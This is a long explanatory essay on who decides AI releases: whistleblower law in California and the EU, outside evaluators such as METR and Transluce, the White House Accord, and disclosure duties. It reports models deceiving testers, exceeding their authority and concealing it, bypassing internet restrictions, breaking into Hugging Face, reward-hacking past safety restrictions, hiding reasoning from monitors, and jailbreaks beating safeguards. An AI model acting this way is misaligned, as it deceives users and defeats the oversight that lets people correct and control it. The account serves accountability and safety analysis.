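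But an assistant that misreports its own work is also a bad product. On CNBC, Altman described the decision as normal business, saying the model would not have been good for users. Safety and commercial concerns favored much the same decision here, whereas in April 2025 the users in the trial had liked the faulty model. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models the week before, after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of those models, but this would have been an awkward time to launch an agent known to exceed its authority. The company did not lose everything it had spent on the model, since it hoped to train later versions from the same base.

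The researchers of 2026 had another advantage over the testers of 2025, because they could point to measurements. Tests had shown that the model deceived people more than its predecessor did, and OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o affair that deception could block a launch. The promise may have helped, although the attack on Hugging Face in July had given the company a more urgent reason to worry about such behaviour. Employees are still in a weak position when they worry about something nobody has learned to measure, as GPT-4o's testers were when they noticed that something was off but had no measure of sycophancy.

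Jackson thought OpenAI had probably made the right decision but found it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. A competitor with the same test results might have released the model. Outsiders must also rely on OpenAI's assurance that it will fix the faults before it releases a successor, and that the unreleased model will do no harm in the meantime. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but added that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. This implies that OpenAI may keep using a model it considers unfit for customers.

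In the same week, OpenAI published guidelines for approving the training of its most capable models. According to thezvi's summary, staff are to record their dissent in a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all approve the run. Thezvi would also like the board and ordinary technical staff to have a veto, so that the power is not limited to one level of management. OpenAI presented the guidelines partly as an aspiration, and they apply to training, which comes well before a release decision. A written dissent would still have been useful in the GPT-4o case, because somebody could later have checked how strongly the testers objected.

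### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Employees who fail to persuade their managers can resign, and many have. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months, as Sharon Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI*. This is one former employee's estimate, and people leave jobs for many reasons. Outsiders may infer from a wave of resignations that something is wrong, but they learn what it is only if the people who left are free to talk.

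In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, refused anyway. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision, which he had not known about. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore his signature. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it and said it would not take their equity.

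An agreement like this also affects people who have no plans to leave. An employee who knows that the company could one day make them choose between money and speaking freely has a reason to avoid becoming known as a critic now. Because the agreement was secret, journalists and regulators could not take it into account when they noticed how little former staff said.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold much information about the risks of their systems that they need not share with governments or the public. Ordinary whistleblower protection offered little help because it covers illegal conduct, and many of the dangers they feared were not illegal.

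The signatories asked the companies for four commitments. A company should not enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks. It should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation. It should tolerate open criticism by current and former staff, provided they protect trade secrets. It should not punish employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

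Companies find the last of these requests the hardest to accept, with some reason, because the letter left it largely to the employee to judge whether the other channels had failed. A mistaken or resentful employee could publish information that helps a competitor or, with a dangerous model, a criminal. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee. This answer met part of the second request. The signatures were a better guide to how safe staff felt, since all four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names.

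### Legal protection in California and Europe

California has since turned parts of these requests into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish certain safety information and protects some of their employees. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

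Roughly, the act treats a risk as catastrophic only if a model will foreseeably risk contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

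An employee who meets these conditions may report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, to a manager or to a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made the report on the investigation every month, and share the reports with the company's officers and directors every quarter. The quarterly sharing is perhaps the most useful part of the act for release decisions, because it gives warnings a second route to the board that bypasses the managers who write the summaries. But a company that releases a new model every few weeks could release several before the board sees a warning this way.

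Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. If they show that their report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins. These rules protect employees reasonably well if their cases fit the definitions.

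The warnings about GPT-4o would probably not have qualified for protection. The testers were judging a model's personality, and flattery is very different from a weapon or a cyberattack, even though OpenAI acknowledged a possible danger to users' mental health. The researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra have a stronger claim, since an agent that exceeds its authority and conceals what it did could be on the way to evading control. They would still have to show a specific and substantial danger, and a tendency in test results may not be enough. Contractors, who do a lot of testing in this industry, are not employees. An employee outside the definition can fall back on California's general whistleblower law, but that law protects only reports of suspected illegality, a limitation criticized in the 2024 letter.

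SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to the press or to outside evaluators, who are not among the recipients the act lists. An employee who goes to an expert evaluator instead of a state lawyer therefore takes a much greater legal risk. In the POLITICO interview, according to Huxiu, the interviewer asked Altman about news that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for giving confidential information to an outside organisation. Altman would not discuss individuals, but said that OpenAI supported outside testing and that people must keep to their confidentiality agreements. Nobody can judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three disclosed.

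The attorney general cannot use SB 53 to stop a release. He can seek fines of up to a million dollars for a breach of the publication rules, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. But a well-documented report from an OpenAI employee would give his office something specific to ask about at the regular meetings that the 2025 memorandum requires. Anthropic's staff can report to the same office, but the office has no comparable agreement with Anthropic.

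In Europe, employees can report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In November 2025, the office opened an encrypted channel for reports of suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are. Follow-up questions matter because a first report is seldom complete, and a regulator that cannot ask them will often have to drop the report.

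The EU's rules on whistleblowers are broader than California's. They cover contractors, former employees and job applicants, and under certain conditions they protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. For breaches of the AI Act, this protection was due to apply from August 2026, about nine months after the AI Office's reporting channel opened. Until then, the office could promise people who used the channel confidentiality but not protection against retaliation. Even now the rules work through the national law of the member states, which is of limited help to an engineer in San Francisco. Like California's general law, they protect reports of a breach, so an employee who thinks a model is lawful but dangerous has less protection.

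### What anonymous reports can establish

An employee with no protected channel can still talk to a journalist, openly or on condition of anonymity. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, spoke openly in September 2026, warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and arguing that the leading companies were not doing enough about the risk. Because he gave his name, people can look at his record and ask what he might gain or lose by speaking. But they can't tell from a prediction about the decade whether a particular model is fit for release.

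People who speak anonymously can be more specific about what is happening inside a company. In November 2026, Madison Mills's Axios report *AI employees sound alarm*, based on more than two dozen sources, described a dispute over unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. These models were far more powerful than anything the companies had released, and many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to deploy future models only internally. Some wanted to stop training new ones altogether, while others thought the problems could be fixed.

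Mills's sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that developers improve their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and earns rewards for passing tests. More capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety restrictions. The second is that researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models had at times hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. If this is right, it weakens the first step in the process, because a tester who cannot trust what the model shows has nothing reliable to put in the summary.

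Several employees said that executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were, and researchers familiar with the models feared that those in charge would choose profit over safety.

The dispute was very likely real, since the story has too many sources to be one disgruntled employee's invention. Public statements also support parts of it. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead had written on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Altman had endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

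But two dozen people cannot show what thousands of employees think. "Many employees" might mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and worried people have more reason to call a reporter than satisfied people do. Some of the sources worked outside OpenAI and Anthropic. The report often treats the two companies together, so readers cannot always tell which one a claim refers to. It also lacks the test results that other researchers would need to check its claims about hidden reasoning. The sources may know the executives well, but their fear that executives will put profit first is still a prediction, and OpenAI had withheld a model in September after its researchers objected.

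Neither company's quoted reply denied that the debate was taking place. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed a recent model's early training to allow for more security.

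Anthropic's reply is a fair objection to the employees who would keep dangerous models inside the company, because the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released either. But neither answer addresses the complaint about executives. To judge that complaint, outsiders would need to know which warnings reached the executives and how they responded. An anonymous source who was not present for those discussions usually doesn't know this.

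## What outside evaluators can see, say and change

An anonymous source can describe a dispute but can rarely provide the test results behind it. Outside evaluators can sometimes get those results, and they attach their names to their findings. But the developer decides which evaluators get access, what they see and, to varying degrees, what they may publish.

### How an evaluation before release works

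An evaluation begins with an agreement on which model the evaluator will test, how long it will have, and what it must keep secret. Under one contract described in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the evaluator may not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. A developer that interprets "confidential" broadly could remove much of a report without disputing any of its findings.

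The developer then supplies a version of the model. The version matters because training may continue until shortly before launch. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2023, when it was still part of another research group. The testers concluded that they could not reliably judge the launched model's dangerous abilities without testing that exact version and giving it some extra training themselves. Extra training can bring out abilities that a model does not normally show. Evaluators may also want a copy with its safeguards switched off, since a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of carrying one out.

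Evaluators typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They may measure what the model can do or look for bad behaviour such as lying. Some evaluators examine the company's safety procedures instead. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, said results become less reliable when evaluators test several agents working together rather than a single model.

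Evaluators also have little time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood got two days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'. Unlike these investigators, evaluators who test a model before release also have a launch date to meet.

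Finally, the evaluator writes a report, and the developer usually reads it before publication and asks for redactions. The developer may also summarise the results in the model's system card. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before developers decide on a release. A conscientious developer will follow this cycle. But a developer that disagrees with a critical report can normally release the model anyway, because the evaluator has no say in the decision.

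### Two government institutes and METR

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do this work for governments, while METR is private.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers | Invitations from developers |
| Payment | British government | US government | Donations; no fee for its 2026 study of Anthropic, but free use of models |
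| Independence | Part of a government ministry | Part of the Commerce Department | Outside government, but needs developers' goodwill for access |
| Freedom to publish | Publishes some results | Publishes some results | Publishes its own conclusions after redactions |

A government institute doesn't need developers' money, so it can risk annoying them. It may still be reluctant to annoy ministers who want the national AI industry to succeed. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their new models before release. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that officials had renegotiated earlier agreements from Joe Biden's presidency. Industry insiders doubt that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has enough expertise and funding to examine models this complex, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI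 And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

The public may not see the results of a pre-release evaluation until after the release. The British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in October 2024, but published their joint report about four weeks after the launch. The American testers had found that publicly known tricks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, and Anthropic kept the model on the market.

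METR has no public authority behind it, but it can be blunt. METR (2026) said in a May review that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey was little evidence of the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. To the credit of both, Anthropic went on working with METR.

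### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had much more inside access for its next study, which examined how much AI was speeding up AI development. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

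METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. Such self-reports are weak evidence, but because the models were unreleased, outsiders would not otherwise have had even those.

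In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If METR is right, a company can cross a warning threshold it set for itself without being sure that it has.

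Readers can check very little of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was still free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

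Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to achieve it. This concern is reasonable, and a cautious evaluator might share it. But by this reasoning, the public will see the least evidence when the findings are most alarming, and will have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

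No release is known to have changed because of the study, which was about the speed of development rather than any particular launch. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis and take new steps on safety and security.

### The embedded evaluators promised in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic permanently. They would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

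As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over publications in their negotiations with evaluators, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors, and one idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently made concessions to some evaluators.

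A week later Anthropic announced that METR had started. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they hide.

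Other outside evaluators working with Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. Starting a new evaluator on a small task is sensible, but it means that the company under review decides whether SecureBio gets those expanded rights.

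OpenAI announced four embedded evaluators on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including anything OpenAI's own tests missed. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. The nonprofit lab Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help monitor training. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Goodfire as an independent assessor, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it look more like a contractor.

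Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff whom OpenAI has individually approved can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased OpenAI model, and read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce can ask for more access and will report any requests that OpenAI refuses. It takes no fee, although OpenAI provides computing resources and office space. Transluce says that this arrangement is "not comparable to 'employee-level'" access.

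Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. This is probably the most valuable term in the agreement, because it gives the committee a source of information besides management. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. So a warning about an unreleased model could reach people with the power to stop that model without becoming public.

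Conversations with OpenAI's employees are more tightly controlled. According to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought only two of them could really talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to talk to people who are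 not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Employees may be cautious anyway. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, an employee who has heard Balesni's account is likely to hesitate before volunteering information to an evaluator.

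The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves some credit for acting voluntarily. But he argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge, and points out that OpenAI now describes them as part of its commitments under a White House agreement and doesn't mention the pledge. The pilots also focus on training and internal use. What OpenAI learns from them may influence a later release, but nobody has asked these evaluators whether a particular model should be released.

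### The trouble with choosing your own examiner

*Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) reports on a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, who then led the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". A company can still influence the result of an outside evaluation, which is meant to solve this problem, if it picks the evaluator, vets the evaluator's staff and decides which documents to hand over. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, concludes from such terms that the assessments are not truly independent.

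The hope of future access probably also affects how evaluators word their criticism, however honest their staff are. Transluce, for example, expects to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access, but the two have not settled the details.

Some evaluators also have money at stake. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet.

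Anthropic replies that evaluators need to be close to a company to understand it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors. It therefore shows evaluators the evidence and has them publish reasoned conclusions. METR's study supports this, because nobody could have estimated the speed of Anthropic's progress from its released models alone. Similarly, only someone with access to the most advanced internal models can check the claim by Mills's sources at Axios that those models sometimes hide their reasoning.

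This is a good argument for close access, but not for letting the developer choose who gets it. Bank examiners work inside large banks and see plenty of confidential information, even though the banks did not select them. A law could give AI evaluators a similar position. Until then, the companies' choice of METR, which has publicly criticised Anthropic, is better evidence of good faith than their choice of a business partner.

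### The White House Accord and the first audit laws

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will check it as well. The internal team and the external auditor or evaluator will report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must ensure that the company fixes any problems.

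The route to the board is useful because evaluators will be able to report there if managers ignore them. But the auditor checks whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company whose controls were too weak by design could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and it creates no new legal duties. Its signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would cover audits and embedded evaluators.

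State legislators have been trying to move outside checks from private contracts into law, in Illinois with SB 315 and in California with SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm. This would have given developers a reason to submit to inspection, but also to look for the most lenient inspector. AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would have required inspectors to enrol with a state agency, to which people could report them for misconduct.

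### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The companies had first wanted the federal government involved. A Chinese summary of the plans, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), says that the White House considered a joint regulator, but that the idea stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

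The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, define what the companies' voluntary safety promises require in practice, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself, or how it would divide that work with CAISI. They did not expect its first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models, although nobody can undo an open-weight release.

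*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. The comparison makes the new plan look stronger than it is. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business, and a federal agency supervises it. But an AI developer that disliked a ruling could leave a purely voluntary authority.

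Accrediting auditors might still help, because a developer would find it harder to hire an unqualified but sympathetic one. But the authority would need people who understand these models, and most of them have ties to the industry. According to 李, the planners had not yet approached everyone on their list of possible scientific advisers, which included Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and advises CAISI. If Barnes took the post, she would help write the standards for accrediting evaluators like her own organisation.

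## What developers tell the public about a release, and when

METR's staff can now read a good deal of Anthropic's internal material that they are not allowed to share outside the company. Everyone else depends largely on what developers publish about themselves, usually a system card for each major model, a safety framework and, at some companies, a risk report.

### What the documents contain

A system card, which some companies call a model card, describes a single model. A good one explains what the developer tested for, how the model performed, which safeguards it has and who else tested it. For example, according to TIME, Google eventually reported in its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had made "significant" though not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. A hospital's security staff could learn from this that attackers might soon have better help from AI.

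In a risk report, a developer argues that the risks from its models are acceptable. Some reports also cover models that only the developer's own staff use. Outsiders can test the argument even if they can't repeat the experiments. METR did so in May 2026 and found that Anthropic had relied too heavily on a staff survey.

A safety framework contains promises about future models, so outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did, but this is difficult when the promises change. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to define the ASL-4 safety level by the time one of its models reached ASL-3, the level below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because its tests suggested that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy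 then in force gave general thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" Anthropic had originally promised.

Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised the system of levels in October 2024. The main list of changes on its website did not mention the dropped promise. A marked-up PDF linked from the same page did, so Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in a place where few readers would look.

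Developers rarely use any of these documents to record who approved a release, who objected, or what would have been lost by delaying it. They also decide which technical information to include. In his September 2026 essay on pacing AI development, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) took this as an admission that a long document may still be incomplete. Amodei gave it as a reason to let evaluators work inside the company.

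Some omissions are sensible. The public should know that a model can help a novice with a dangerous virus, but it does not need the prompts that got past the safeguards or the steps the model got right. A developer that has found a weakness in its defences also needs time to repair it before potential attackers learn of it. However, outsiders cannot easily tell an omission made for security from one made to avoid embarrassment. This problem is smaller when redactions are marked and an evaluator has read the redacted text, as in METR's study of Anthropic.

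### The case of Gemini 2.5 Pro

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of frontier models (the most capable of their time) before deploying them, and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in testing. The commitments were voluntary, and no country enforced them. At a White House meeting in July 2023, Google had made a similar promise to publish safety reports, according to Fortune (2025).

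On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Nine days later Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card with the production version. She called the release "experimental" and said Google wanted to offer the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. But a few days before she spoke, the company had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, and had written on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

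Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety and nothing about outside testing. On 28 April it replaced the card with a 17-page version that mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. Nolan (2025) writes in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that a longer report followed in late June. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, says in its background paper *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that none of the reports up to June named the testers or disclosed whether they included governments.

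If Doshi was right that Google had already run its tests, the company had results to report on the day of the release. It may have needed time to write them up, but it could have delayed the release until the write-up was ready.

In July the British minister Feryal Clark answered a parliamentary question about the government's assessment of Google's compliance, but she gave no assessment. She said that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the UK AI Security Institute was in discussions with all major developers. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), she also welcomed a framework that Google had recently published.

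PauseAI's volunteers had meanwhile been emailing members of Parliament. On 29 August the group published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Sixty British parliamentarians signed it, including a former defence secretary. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to disclose which outside testers examined each model and when.

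Google told journalists that it was fulfilling its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It also told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it conceded that the UK AI Security Institute had received the model only after the release. The institute's findings therefore could not have influenced the decision to release it.

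Google's best defence is that it had promised only to consider outside evaluations where appropriate, which let it decide when they were appropriate. The critics were clearly right about disclosure, because for five months Google did not say whether a government had taken part in the testing, even when Fortune asked directly.

The letter only got Google to disclose some names and an awkward fact. The company's press statement contained no timetable and no new definition of deployment, and PauseAI UK's page for the letter shows no reply from Hassabis. The parliamentarians had questioned the company and judged its conduct, as Bovens's forum does, but could punish it only with publicity.

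Other companies were also late or said little in 2025. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up the results, in February and published its safety report 22 days later. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because some other OpenAI models did better on many tests. Meta's card for Llama 4 gave about as little detail as Google's first one. At the end of August, TIME reported that xAI had still published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said the group had singled out Google because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

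### Disclosure duties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 might have made Google's delay illegal if it had been in force in March 2025. The act covers models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, which only a few companies can afford. The developer of such a model must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying the model or a substantially modified version of it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the report must include the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way for people to contact the developer.

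A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its own safety framework. It can publish this summary in a system card. Whether a model is covered depends on how much computing power went into it, not on whether the company has a better one. OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1 would therefore not have worked, although the model may still have been too small to be covered.

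These requirements are modest. A developer may publish its report "concurrently" with the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object before the release. If the weights are open, people will have copied the model before anyone has finished reading the report. A short summary is enough, and the developer doesn't have to name its evaluators, though the British parliamentarians wanted it to. The duty to report test results also covers only catastrophic risks, so OpenAI could have launched the sycophantic version of GPT-4o without reporting anything about its sycophancy.

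SB 53's definition of deployment may create another gap. It covers making a model available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could argue, much as Doshi did, that an experimental release serves to collect feedback. A court would probably find this hard to believe of a release to hundreds of millions of people, but might accept it for a release to one to ten thousand.

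SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. This would have made Anthropic's dropped promise on ASL-4 much easier to notice. But a company may still weaken its framework, and could release a model under the weaker rules before it has to publish them. Companies also have a reason to make vaguer promises, since they can be fined for breaking them.

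The public gets much less information about internal deployment. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. All these reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual account of the incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. So if OpenAI withholds a model from customers and uses it internally, as it may have done with GPT-6.1 Astra, SB 53 does not entitle the public to a report on it.

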